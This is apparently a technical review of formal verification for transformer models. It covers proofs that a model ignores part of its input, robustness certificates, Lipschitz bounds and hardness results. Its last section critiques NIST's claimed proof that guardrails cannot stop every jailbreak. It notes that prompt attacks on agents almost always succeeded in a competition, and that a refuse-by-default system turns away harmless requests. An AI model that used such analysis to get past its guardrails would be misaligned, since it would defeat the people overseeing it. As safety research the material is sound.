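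Next, the algorithm computes lower and upper bounds on the attention score that the last token can give to each position. At a fixed position, the token is known and only the normalisation can vary. At a free position, the algorithm also tries every token in the vocabulary. Each score is a sum of many products, and the algorithm takes the worst value of each product separately, even if no single input could produce all of these values.

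These limits determine how much of the attention the free tokens can take. Their share is greatest when every free token has its highest possible score and every fixed token has its lowest:

largest free share = A / (A + B)

Here A is the sum of exp(highest score) over the free positions, and B is the sum of exp(lowest score) over the fixed ones. In the example with 400 fixed and 20 free tokens, equal scores would give the free tokens 20/420 of the attention, or 4.8%. If all the scores lie between −1 and 1, the free share can reach 20e / (20e + 400/e), or 27%. With scores between −2 and 2, it can reach 73%. Lengthening the fixed text to 4,000 tokens lowers the maximum to 3.6% for scores between −1 and 1.

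The algorithm then turns the shares into a limit on how far the attention output can move:

W_attn ≤ 2(F_max − F_min)·a + 2R_max·b + c

F is the fixed tokens' share of the attention and R is the free tokens' share. The sizes a and b are the largest entries in the vectors that the fixed and free tokens contribute, and c allows for the effect of normalisation on the fixed tokens' vectors.

The MLP at the last position sees only that position's vector. The token there is fixed, so the vector varies only through normalisation, by at most some amount e. The algorithm multiplies e by the MLP's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. It adds e once more for the copy of the vector that bypasses both the attention and the MLP, and multiplies the total by the Lipschitz constant of the final matrix:

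W ≤ L_out · (W_attn + L_MLP · e + e)

The factor L_out can be large because it allows every entry of the vector to move by the full amount in whichever direction most affects one logit. If a logit depended on 512 entries with weights of size 0.05, L_out would be about 26, and moving each entry by 0.1 would add 2.6 to the bound on the logit's change. The algorithm's bound must hold even if these movements don't cancel, as with the leftover matrices in Gross and colleagues' proofs.

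The published proof of the attention bound has gaps in this general version. The formula in the main text multiplies c by the free tokens' share, but the derivation in the appendix gives the fixed tokens' share, which is normally much larger. The derivation also treats the change in the fixed tokens' total share as a limit on the changes in their individual weights, but a change in normalisation could move attention between fixed tokens without changing the total. These problems disappear when normalisation is constant, as in the narrower version of the algorithm.

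### Reordering a single string

In the narrower version, only the order of the free tokens can change. The researchers show why this matters with two snippets of code. One sets a = 1 and then b = a + 1, and the other reverses these lines, so it uses a before defining it. A model that gives the same output for every ordering of the tokens doesn't distinguish the working snippet from the broken one. Checking every ordering is still impractical, since 20 different tokens can be ordered in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways.

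Reordering tokens doesn't change the mean or variance of any entry, so the algorithm can calculate the normalisation exactly. The last token's vector is then constant, as are the outputs of the MLP and the bypass, and the terms c and e become zero. The fixed tokens' attention scores are also known exactly. If those scores were all 0 in the earlier example, and the free tokens' scores could still range from −1 to 1, the free tokens' largest possible share of attention would fall from 27% to 12%.

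The order of the free tokens still matters because rotary encoding makes each score depend on position. A simple method picks the highest-scoring free token for each position, but it may use one token many times. The researchers get a tighter limit with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem, that must use each token exactly once. The program may split a token between positions, but problems of this form always have a best solution that doesn't, so the program finds the true maximum and minimum of the free tokens' total weight before softmax divides by the sum.

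Later steps still loosen the bound somewhat. Suppose all the contributed entries lie between −1 and 1 and the free share lies between 1.8% and 12%, as in the example with fixed scores of 0. The formula for W_attn gives 0.44, although no entry of the attention output could change by more than 0.24. The formula adds the worst change in the fixed tokens' contribution to the worst change in the free tokens' contribution, but the two can't occur together.

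### The experiment on news text

Stambler and colleagues tested the permutation version on a model they had trained to predict the next token in AG News, a collection of news articles. The model has one layer and represents each token as an embedding vector with 512 entries. Training took 20 passes through the data. The researchers didn't run the general version, so the experiment doesn't prove that the model ignores arbitrary text.

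They tried three types of fixed string, each up to 500 tokens long: random letters, digits and punctuation; sentences from the AG News test set; and the phrase "what is it" repeated many times. The free tokens came from either a slightly altered version of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech or a sentence from Hemingway's *The Old Man and the Sea*. The last token was always a question mark.

The algorithm found fixed strings for which the next token provably stays the same however the free passage is reordered. The limit on W tended to fall as the fixed string grew, but it fell steadily only for the repeated phrase. Below about 180 tokens, both the limit and the gap between the top two logits stayed nearly flat. The limit then dropped sharply near 180 tokens and again near 350. The researchers call these drops a "phase transition" and don't explain them. Based on attention shares alone,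 we would expect a smoother decline, so something specific to this model or these strings is probably involved.

The linear program helped most when the fixed string consisted of news sentences and the free tokens came from Hemingway. The paper compares the limit on W with the gap it must stay below, but not with the changes in logits that real reorderings cause. It therefore doesn't show how tight the limits are or how many "Inconclusive" results come from loose limits.

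Each proof covers only the next token, but if that token is the same for every ordering, the researchers can treat it as fixed text and run the test again for the following one. For the Hamlet passage with repeated or random fixed strings, the limit stayed mostly constant and the proof kept working as the model generated more tokens. For the longer Hemingway passage and the news sentences, the limit rose after a few tokens and the proof failed.

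### The value of proving a failure

The model in this experiment is closer to a real language model than the one that picks the largest of four numbers, because it has an MLP, normalisation and rotary encoding and was trained on ordinary text. Unlike Gross and colleagues' accuracy bounds, the result is a worst-case guarantee, so it holds for every ordering it covers. But it covers only orderings of one passage after one fixed string, and replacing a single word requires a new proof.

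Ignoring part of the input is usually a defect. A model that gives the same next token for every ordering of a passage can't answer questions that depend on the order. The researchers suggest using proofs that a model ignores part of its input to find inputs on which it must be wrong. One example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones. Changing any one digit changes the correct answer, so a model that ignores even a few digits will get some strings wrong.

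Another proposed use of the method is to show that no prompt can make a model perform a task. Suppose that two inputs require different answers, but both overwhelm the model and lead to the same token. Then no added prompt within the length limit could make the model answer both correctly. This argument needs the general version, since a prompt can contain any words. There is no example from a trained model yet.

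The algorithm can't certify the opposite, that a model takes all of its input into account. If two free strings produce different tokens, this shows only that the model responds to some of the differences between them.

### Longer texts and deeper models

Stambler and colleagues could extend their calculation to several layers with Lipschitz constants, but they say the resulting bounds are too loose to be useful. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) likewise notes that proof and verification methods still work only on small models because they are hard to scale.

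Theorems about deeper transformers show that something like overwhelming must happen eventually. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) proved that certain different inputs can lead to almost identical vectors at the last position. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to transformers of any depth with bounded position encodings, including rotary encoding. If two texts end in the same token and differ in a small enough fraction of the others, the model's output probabilities are nearly the same for both.

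It follows that a model that learns to continue an endless string of zeros, always favouring zero by some minimum margin, can't also learn a sequence of zeros with ones at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Once the sequence is long enough, the ones are too rare to affect the model's output. The theorem allows for only a fixed number of generated tokens, so it leaves open what a model can do if it writes out more reasoning for longer inputs.

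Pasten and colleagues also looked for this insensitivity in full-size language models. In one test, they gave each model pairs of prompts that differed in a single token, which introduced a syntax error into a short Python function. Across 100 functions, Llama 3 8B Instruct responded to the difference in 21% of cases and phi-4 in none. These results are empirical, and a model could miss an error for reasons unrelated to the theorem. The theorem guarantees that each model has a threshold but doesn't give its value, so it can't establish whether these prompts fall within it.

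Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, give a rate. In a transformer with L layers, changing one token other than the last moves the output by at most

C · (ln n)^(L−1) / n

where n is the length of the text and C is a constant that depends on the model. They also constructed transformers that reach this rate up to a constant factor, so nobody can prove a faster one for all transformers. For a single layer the bound is C/n, which shrinks tenfold when the text becomes ten times longer. For 32 layers and a million tokens, the part of the formula after C is about 10²⁹, and it doesn't fall below 1 until the text has about 10⁶⁸ tokens. Qiao and colleagues don't calculate C for any trained model. In their proof it grows exponentially with the largest attention score, so for realistic lengths the theorem gives no usable limit on the logits of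 a deep model, and the half-gap test has nothing to work with.

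## Certifying that small changes to the input leave the output unchanged

A robustness certificate proves that a model's output for one input stays the same under every change in a given set of small changes. If the model labels a film review positive, for example, the certificate proves that it would also label every changed version positive. This goal is narrower than that of Stambler and colleagues, who wanted to let whole stretches of text vary, and researchers have achieved it for deeper models.

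The changes may be synonym swaps. If ten words in a review have five synonyms each, there are 6¹⁰ versions, or about 60 million. More often, researchers let the embedding vectors of one or more words move by up to a radius ε. The allowed vectors for each word fill a ball around the original one, and almost none of them belongs to a real word. For an image, the allowed versions are usually those in which no pixel's brightness changes by more than ε.

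A verifier, the program that looks for a proof, works with the margin, which is the logit of the original label minus the highest other logit. If the margin stays above zero for every input in the set, the label can't change. Finding the margin's exact minimum is too hard in the worst case, so most verifiers calculate a lower bound instead. A positive bound proves that the label is stable, while a negative one is inconclusive.

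### Bound propagation

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with a range. If x lies between −1 and 1, then 2x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, and a ReLU turns that range into 0 to 3. The verifier carries the ranges forward layer by layer until it has a range for the margin. This takes only a few times as much computation as running the model.

Intervals discard the connections between numbers that depend on the same input. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, one neuron computes x + 1, another computes x, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The answer is always 1, but subtracting the range −1 to 1 from the range 0 to 2 gives −1 to 3. Later layers start from this overly wide range and widen it further.

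Linear bounds preserve more of the connections between neurons. For each neuron, the verifier stores one linear function that never exceeds the neuron's value and another that never falls below it. In the example, both neurons are linear functions of x, so subtracting them gives exactly 1. Nonlinear steps still need an approximation. If a ReLU's input z lies between −1 and 1, its output is at most (z + 1)/2 and at least αz, for any slope α from 0 to 1.

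By substituting such lines from the output back to the input, the verifier gets a linear function w · x + b that never exceeds the margin. If each entry of the original input x₀ can move by up to ε, then

margin ≥ w · x₀ + b − ε Σ |wᵢ|

CROWN, from 2018, is a widely used method of this type. Its successor α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest bound. Branch and bound splits the problem into smaller cases and bounds each one separately, which is slower but more precise.

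### Why attention is harder

In an MLP, the verifier multiplies varying inputs by fixed weights. In attention, the queries and keys both depend on the input, so every score is a sum of products of two varying numbers. Softmax then divides one varying number by another, and the resulting attention weights multiply values that also vary.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, presented the first verifier that could handle this. They enclose each product xy between two planes. Let lₓ and l_y be the lowest possible values of x and y. Then (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives the lower plane:

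xy ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·l_y

If x and y both lie between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is −x − y − 1. This equals the product xy whenever x or y is −1, but when both are 1 it is −3, while the product is 1.

In that example, x + y − 1 is also a valid lower plane, and it is exact wherever x or y equals 1. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, use both planes. Any weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound, so they can mix the planes differently for each product. One version of their method uses a quick rule to pick one of the two planes. A slower version adjusts all the mixtures together by gradient descent to raise the lower limit on the margin.

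For softmax, Shi and colleagues bound the exponentials, their sum and the division one after another, without using the fact that the weights sum to one. Several groups have since tightened these bounds. Wei and colleagues derived curved bounds on each weight in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023), and a 2024 method called GaLileo uses improved linear ones. *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022) calculates the exact radius around an input within which the prediction stays the same, but only for models that replace softmax with a simpler function called sparsemax.

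### The exact extremes of a softmax average

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) found that earlier softmax bounds are looser than necessary because they bound the weights before considering the numbers those weights multiply. *Vertex-Softmax* solves the combined problem exactly.

At this point, the verifier has a range for each attention score. It also has a number cⱼ for each token, which measures how much attention to that token adds to the margin. With yⱼ = exp(scoreⱼ), the contribution of attention is

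Σ cⱼyⱼ / Σ yⱼ

This is an average of the numbers cⱼ, weighted by softmax. The verifier needs the lowest possible value of this average, and the argument for the highest is the same.

Raising one token's score while holding the others constant gives that token more weight and pulls the average toward its number. Across the whole range of the score, the average therefore rises if that number is above the average of the other tokens and falls if it is below. Either way, the highest value occurs at one end of the range. Applying this to each token in turn shows that some maximum has every score at the top or bottom of its range, which is a corner of the box of allowed scores.

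A box for 49 tokens has 2⁴⁹ corners, about 560 trillion, but most of them can't be the maximum. At the maximum, every token whose number is above the average must have its highest score, and every token whose number is below it must have its lowest, since otherwise changing that token's score would raise the average further. So if the verifier sorts the tokens from the largest number to the smallest, it only has to find where to switch from highest scores to lowest, which leaves 50 candidates for 49 tokens.

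Suppose that three tokens have the numbers 3, 1 and 0, and that each score can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Each y then lies between 1 and e, about 2.718, and there are four candidates:

| Tokens with a score of 1 | Weighted average |
|---|---|
| None | 4/3 = 1.33 |
| The 3 | (3e + 1)/(e + 2) = 1.94 |
| The 3 and the 1 | 4e/(2e + 1) = 1.69 |
| All three | 4/3 = 1.33 |

The exact maximum is 1.94. Bounding each weight separately gives a looser bound. No weight can exceed e/(e + 2), or 0.576, so the average can't exceed 3 × 0.576 + 1 × 0.576 = 2.30. That calculation assigns two tokens 0.576 of the attention each, which adds up to more than 1. Requiring the weights to sum to 1 lowers the bound to 2.00. This is still too high because, when the first token has a weight of 0.576, the separate ranges allow the other two to have 0.269 and 0.155, although each must actually have 0.212.

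A verifier that has only the score ranges and the numbers cⱼ can't improve on the exact answer, because it can't rule out the best corner. A tighter limit would require more information, for example that two of the scores always rise together.

### Results on small image models

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added this calculation to a CROWN-style verifier. They tested it on small image classifiers that have a single attention layer and treat each square patch of a picture as a token. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles). Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. The certified rate is the share of images for which the proof succeeds.

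| Task | ε | CROWN | With exact softmax bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| MNIST, all ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, with MLP | 0.02 | 5.6% | 14.0% |
| CIFAR-10, with MLP | 0.01 | 0.4% | 2.6% |

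The MNIST figures cover only images that the model classifies correctly, while the last two rows count misclassified images as failures. The models in those two rows correctly classify 70.8% and 34.6% of images.

The improvement is largest in models with no MLP after the attention layer, on the easy task of telling a 0 from a 1. With an MLP, the verifier has to approximate more nonlinear steps, and an exact answer for softmax doesn't help with those. For these models, the researchers calculate both the CROWN bound and their own and use the better one. This takes 1.13 seconds per image in a test on MNIST, compared with 0.11 for CROWN alone. Sorting takes about 0.02% of that time, and computing the ranges it needs takes nearly all the rest.

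The method also compares well with slower verifiers. In one test with four tokens and 24 trials, it certified 50% of the cases in 0.04 seconds each, while α-CROWN certified 25% in 1.8 seconds each and branch and bound certified 29% in an average of 395 seconds. On a model with several attention heads and a residual connection, α-CROWN did better at ε = 0.03, certifying 41.0% of cases to the new method's 33.7%, but at ε = 0.05 the new method certified 16.3% and α-CROWN 6.7%.

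Longer inputs remain difficult to certify. On artificial attention problems with four tokens, the exact calculation certified 18.0% of cases, while Wei and colleagues' bounds certified 12.8%. With 32 or more tokens, neither method certified any of the 600 cases, although the exact calculation still gave tighter bounds and ran faster.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attribute the remaining looseness to other parts of the verifier. The verifier treats the scores as independent, although they often move together. It bounds the numbers cⱼ separately from the scores, although both depend on the same image. It also assumes the worst case for each position's attention separately, although there may be no single image that produces all of these worst cases at once.

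### Deeper models

Shi and colleagues found that the bounds loosen quickly as layers are added. They trained models with one, two and three layers on Yelp reviews and calculated a radius within which the embedding of one word could provably move without changing the label. They also tried every word in the vocabulary as a replacement to find the nearest one that did change the label. The true radius can't be larger than the distance to that word.

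| Layers | Radius from intervals | Radius from linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The last column barely changes, so the deeper models don't seem much more sensitive to real word swaps. But the provable radius falls from 48% to 7% of the distance to the nearest word that changes the label. These percentages may make the bounds look looser than they are, because a point between words could also change the label, which would make the true radius smaller than that distance. The averages come from only ten reviews, but the trend fits how small errors add up in Gross and colleagues' proofs when nothing guarantees that they cancel.

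Liu and colleagues argue that tighter bounds can offset part of this growth. They tested ten models with up to six layers, including the four-layer TinyBERT, all trained on film or restaurant reviews. Their radii were about the same as those from Shi and colleagues' method for one-layer models, and up to 3.6 times as large for six-layer models. Their method took about 86 times as long on a six-layer film-review model, averaging 16 minutes instead of 11 seconds. The ratio was roughly the same for the one-layer model, so the relative slowdown didn't grow with depth.

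Verifiers can handle larger networks when the architecture is simpler than a transformer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes a benchmark of two vision transformers, one with two layers and one with three. Its designers kept the models small because transformers are hard to verify. They also replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which divides by a constant after training. The same contest includes an image network without attention that has 138 million weights, although some of its tests change only a single pixel.

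Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended certification to larger language models with a different method. They approximate the whole stack of layers by a linear function around the original input and add an allowance for the error, rather than bounding each layer in turn. Within attention, they keep the products of queries and keys as quadratic expressions and require the attention weights to sum to one.

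With this method, they report that BERT-tiny, a small text classifier, keeps the same label for 95% of test cases at a radius of 0.002. A search for counterexamples showed that at most 98% could be stable. For GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, they report that the top next token stays ahead of the other 19 leading candidates for 45 of 50 inputs. When they include the rest of the vocabulary, the number drops to 20 inputs.

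These multi-layer results aren't strictly proofs, because Zhang and colleagues estimate the error allowance from samples and multiply it by 1.5 or 2 for safety. They also derive a fully proven allowance, but in a four-layer test model it was at least 75 times larger than the sampled one. They found no counterexamples in 450 tests. For attention in the first layer of GPT-2, where this allowance isn't needed, they prove that the most-attended token stays the same in 70.2% of cases at a radius of 0.001.

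### The Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant is a simpler way to bound how much a model's output changes when its input does. Stambler and colleagues used one for the MLP in their model. If a whole network's constant is 5, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5. By the half-gap test, the label then stays the same if the top logit leads the next by more than 1.

The Lipschitz constant of a matrix is its largest singular value, if distance is Euclidean, and the constant of ReLU is 1. Multiplying the constants of successive steps gives an upper limit on the constant of the whole network, so ten steps with a constant of 2 give a limit of 1,024. This takes little computation, but the limit soon becomes loose because it assumes that every step stretches the same change as much as it can.

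No finite constant limits how fast the output of ordinary attention can change across all possible inputs. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved this in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* by considering a token at zero, surrounded by tokens that are far apart. Suppose that each token is a single number, the score between two tokens is their product, and the tokens are 0, M and −M. The first token has a score of zero with all three, so it attends to them equally and its output is 0. If it moves slightly above zero, attention shifts toward M, and the output moves about (2M² + 1)/3 times as far as the token did. That factor is 67 when M is 10 and 6,667 when M is 100, and it grows without limit as M increases.

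*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that attention's lack of a finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs matters little in practice. A model has finitely many possible inputs, so their vectors can't be arbitrarily large, and attention has a finite constant on any bounded set. But that constant can be too large to be useful. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, notes that the usual bounds on it grow with the length of the text and the size of the vectors. Kim and colleagues proposed a version of attention that compares vectors by distance and has a finite constant for any given text length, but a certificate for that design doesn't apply to a model with ordinary attention.

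Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, derived an exact formula for the softmax step. Suppose that every score can move by a tiny amount δ. At temperature 1, the total change in the attention weights, adding up increases and decreases, is at most θδ, where

θ = 4 × max p(S)(1 − p(S))

Here S is any group of tokens and p(S) is the share of attention it receives. The factor θ is 1 if some group has exactly half the attention and 0 if one token has all of it. If one token has 90%, θ is 0.36.

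Attention can remain sensitive even as training concentrates it on fewer tokens. Emadi measured both properties early in the training of three models with 774 million parameters. The average attention weight on the most-attended token rose from 0.010 to 0.174, but in every layer sampled, θ stayed close to 1 for at least half of the positions. Attention can be quite concentrated and still split into two nearly equal halves. Where θ is close to 1, replacing its worst-case value with the actual one would hardly tighten a bound.

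Emadi also derived a limit on how much a complete attention layer can amplify a change to its input. The limit doesn't grow with the length of the text, provided that the vectors are bounded and the change is measured at the worst-affected position, but it can still be large. It is 4,112 for vectors of length 1,024, 16 heads of size 64, entries of typical size 1 and weight matrices whose largest singular value is 1. Multiplying the limits for two such layers in a row gives about 17 million.

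### One input at a time, and what counts as a small change

Each certificate covers only one input and those near it, so researchers usually run the verifier on many test inputs and report the fraction it certifies, as Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi do. If the test inputs are a random sample, that fraction also estimates the rate for the population they came from. A certificate doesn't show that the label is correct, because a model can provably give the same wrong label to an input and every input near it.

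Certifying even a small neighbourhood can reveal something that testing a single input doesn't. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2 small, 0.1 and 0.10, that pick out repeated names. Zhang and colleagues tested both on 60 sentences at a radius of 0.0005. They could prove that the most-attended token stayed the same in every sentence for head 0.10, but in only one for head 0.1. Shi and colleagues found that words with a small certified radius tended to carry the sentiment of a review, such as "terrible" and "best", while those with a large radius were mostly full stops and words like "the".

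The choice of neighbourhood is a more basic problem for text. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around a word's embedding may contain few meaningful words. The radii of 0.001 to 0.002 that Zhang and colleagues use are 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so a certificate at those radii doesn't cover even one word swap. A ball large enough to include a synonym may also include words with another meaning, for which the label should change.

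Defenders of the approach reply that the ball is only one possible set. Liu and colleagues suggest using their verifier with boxes that other researchers have drawn around the embeddings of meaningful alternatives. Zhang and colleagues tried sets containing five paraphrases of a sentence and the mixtures between them. These sets extend up to 3,500 times as far as the small balls. On BERT-tiny, they proved for some positions that the most-attended token stayed the same across the whole set. That result concerns attention in the first layer, not the final label, and a sixth paraphrase could still lie outside the set.

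For models that combine images and text, *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses text prompts to specify a type of change and calculates an interval over which the prediction stays the same. This specification is closer to what people mean by a small change, but it makes the guarantee depend on how well the model's own embeddings represent that change.

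## What computational hardness results rule out

Verifiers such as CROWN often return no answer, and tighter bounds have only partly fixed this. Complexity theorists have proved that no method can be fast, sound and complete for every network, so some failures are unavoidable. Each theorem depends on assumptions about the type of network, the length of its input and the precision of its arithmetic. Some of these assumptions don't hold for any model on a real computer.

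### Logic puzzles inside a ReLU network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied networks made only of matrix multiplications and ReLUs, with no attention. A user sets linear limits on the inputs and outputs, then asks whether any allowed input can produce an output within the output limits. If those output limits describe a failure, the answer "no" proves that no allowed input can cause it.

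This problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, and here the check is running the network once. NP-complete also means that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, so a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

The proof turns a logic puzzle named 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each with three terms, and each term is a variable or its negation. The task is to make every clause true by choosing which variables are true. In the network, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The negation of x is 1 − x, and the value of a clause with terms p, q and r is

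1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r)

Each clause's value is 0 if all three of its terms are false and 1 otherwise. The ReLU keeps the value at 1 when two or three terms are true. A last neuron adds up the values of the n clauses, and the output limit requires a total of exactly n. A permitted input therefore exists only if the puzzle has a solution. The translation takes little work, since a puzzle with a thousand clauses needs only about a thousand ReLUs for its clauses.

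The inputs must also be exactly 0 or 1, which linear constraints can't ensure directly. For each input x, Katz and colleagues require ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to lie between 0 and ε, where ε is a small number. This step fails as published because x = 0.5 makes the expression 0, which the constraint allows. Requiring the expression to equal ε instead forces x to be 0 or 1 and repairs the proof.

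The result also applies to transformers whose MLPs use ReLU, at least in designs without layer normalisation. Setting the value matrices to zero removes the effect of attention and leaves an ordinary ReLU network, so a general verifier for such transformers must also solve these puzzles.

### Searching inputs of any length

Unlike a ReLU network, which has a fixed number of inputs, a transformer can read texts of different lengths. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether an algorithm can decide if a transformer encoder accepts at least one text. The encoders it considers read a whole text and return one number, as a spam filter might. Many safety questions also concern whether a certain kind of input exists, since proving that a failure never occurs means proving that no input causes it.

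The problem is undecidable for one class of encoders, which means no algorithm gives the right answer for every encoder in the class, however long it runs. These encoders take texts of any length. They use hard attention, which divides the weight equally among the positions with the highest score, and they pass the scores through a small ReLU network. The vector for position i contains both i and the sum 1 + 2 + … + i.

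The proof uses a puzzle in which tiles form a triangle, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on, and rules limit which tiles may be next to each other. Puzzles of this kind are undecidable because each row can represent one step of a computer program, so a complete tiling exists only if the program stops.

Sälzer and colleagues build an encoder that reads the tiles as text, row by row, and accepts only correct tilings. Its first two layers compute each tile's row and column, which is why the position vector needs the sum. In the third layer, attention heads look up the neighbouring tiles. For example, the tile below one in the row of three is three positions later in the text. The fourth layer checks that no rule violation was found at any position. An algorithm that could tell whether this encoder accepts any text would also solve the puzzle.

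The problem remains undecidable if the number of bits in each calculation grows only logarithmically with the text's length. It becomes decidable if either the text's length or the number of bits has a fixed limit.

| Encoder | Length of text | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hard attention, exact or logarithmic precision | Unlimited | Undecidable |
| Hard attention | At most n, difficulty measured against n | NP-complete |
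| Hard attention | At most n, difficulty measured against the number of digits in n | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Softmax or hard attention, fixed precision, repeating position vectors | Unlimited | Decidable, in NEXPTIME |
| Fixed precision, any position vectors | Unlimited | Decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |

NEXPTIME is like NP, except that checking a solution may take exponentially long. Mathematicians have proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-hard problem, so this limit doesn't depend on the unproven belief that P ≠ NP.

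With fixed precision, a model can represent only a limited set of numbers, and attention can't distinguish all the positions in a very long text. If the encoder accepts such a text, removing some passage leaves the result unchanged. A search for an accepted text can therefore stop at some maximum length, but that length may be exponential in the size of the model.

Real models have fixed precision and a maximum input length, so the undecidability results don't strictly apply to them. The complexity results are more relevant, although Sälzer and colleagues proved hardness only for hard attention and left the softmax case open. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) cites a later proof that verification is also undecidable for softmax attention if precision is finite but has no upper limit.

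### Models that write out their reasoning

An encoder finishes in a single pass, so running it once gives its output for a particular text. A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering may continue for any number of steps. Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* that such models can carry out any computation that a computer can, so even a question about a single prompt can be undecidable.

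Earlier proofs of this kind relied on hard attention. The new one uses softmax attention to simulate a counter machine, a simple computer with finitely many states and a few counters. At each step, the machine checks which counters are at zero, adds to or subtracts from them, and moves to a new state. Counter machines are slow, but they can compute anything an ordinary computer can. The transformer writes tokens that record the machine's steps, and recovers a counter's value by comparing the number of earlier tokens that stand for additions with the number that stand for subtractions. Softmax attention is well suited to counting because, with equal weights on all earlier positions, it computes the share of each kind of token.

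The theorem assumes that the model always picks the token with the highest logit and can write as many tokens as it needs. It also assumes that the model multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length, because ordinary softmax spreads its weight too thinly over long texts. To handle every kind of input, the model needs a position encoding that adjusts the score between two tokens according to their relative positions. Without one, the counting programs used in the proof can't even recognise palindromes.

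Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever stop. It follows that no algorithm can decide for every transformer of this type whether it will ever write a given token in response to a given prompt. A limit on output length removes this obstacle for a single prompt, because the model can be run until it stops or reaches the limit. Checking a claim about all prompts this way is still impractical, because there are far too many to run.

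### NIST's proof about guardrails

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can protect an AI system against every malicious prompt. The proof, by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, appears in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025). NIST concludes that there will always be some prompt that makes a system disregard its rules.

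Vassilev starts with a policy that blocks certain prompts. The set of blocked prompts is infinite, because adding harmless words to a blocked prompt gives a longer prompt that the policy should also block. He also assumes a checker, a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof and approves the statement only if it is true and the proof is valid.

Gödel proved in 1931 that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth without also leading to contradictions. Vassilev adapts a version of this theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs. For a blocked prompt x and a number n, he considers the statement

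"every program that outputs x is longer than n bits"

There are only finitely many programs of up to n bits, and each outputs at most one prompt, so there are infinitely many blocked prompts that no such program outputs. Suppose the checker approved a proof of this for at least one blocked prompt. A search program could then go through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker approves such a proof. The only part of this program that depends on n is the number n itself, which takes about 20 bits to write down if n is a million. For a large enough n, the search program is therefore shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program this short can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker never approves such a proof for large enough n.

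The argument works for prompts of unlimited length, but the conclusion about jailbreaks (prompts that get past the guardrails) doesn't follow from it. The unprovable statements concern how long a program must be to print a prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful or whether a filter would catch it, and the policy already blocks the prompts in question. Vassilev offers only one sentence to connect the theorem to jailbreaks.

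A system that refuses every prompt is a counterexample. It blocks infinitely many prompts, so the theorem applies to it, but nobody can jailbreak it. A slightly more useful system answers only questions from an approved list and refuses everything else by default, so it doesn't have to prove that a prompt is harmful.

A system that refuses by default turns away many harmless requests. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) is an impossibility theorem about this type of error in vetting AI agents. The error is a serious problem for a general-purpose chatbot, because its users ask questions that nobody has approved in advance. Vassilev's theorem doesn't establish that no useful chatbot can be fully secure, though that may be true.

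His version for prompts of limited length has a further problem when the checker is large. A program that prints a prompt never needs to be much longer than the prompt, so once n is large enough, the statement is false for every prompt within the limit. The proof also needs n to be larger than the search program, which contains the checker. If the checker is big enough, the statement is false for every n that the proof can use, and the checker is right not to approve it. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem, although the theorem is supposed to supply a *true* statement that the checker can't verify.

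NIST advises searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails against them, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds, so that attacks require more resources than attackers have. This is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from experience. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents almost always succeeded.

### Hiding an algorithm in the weights

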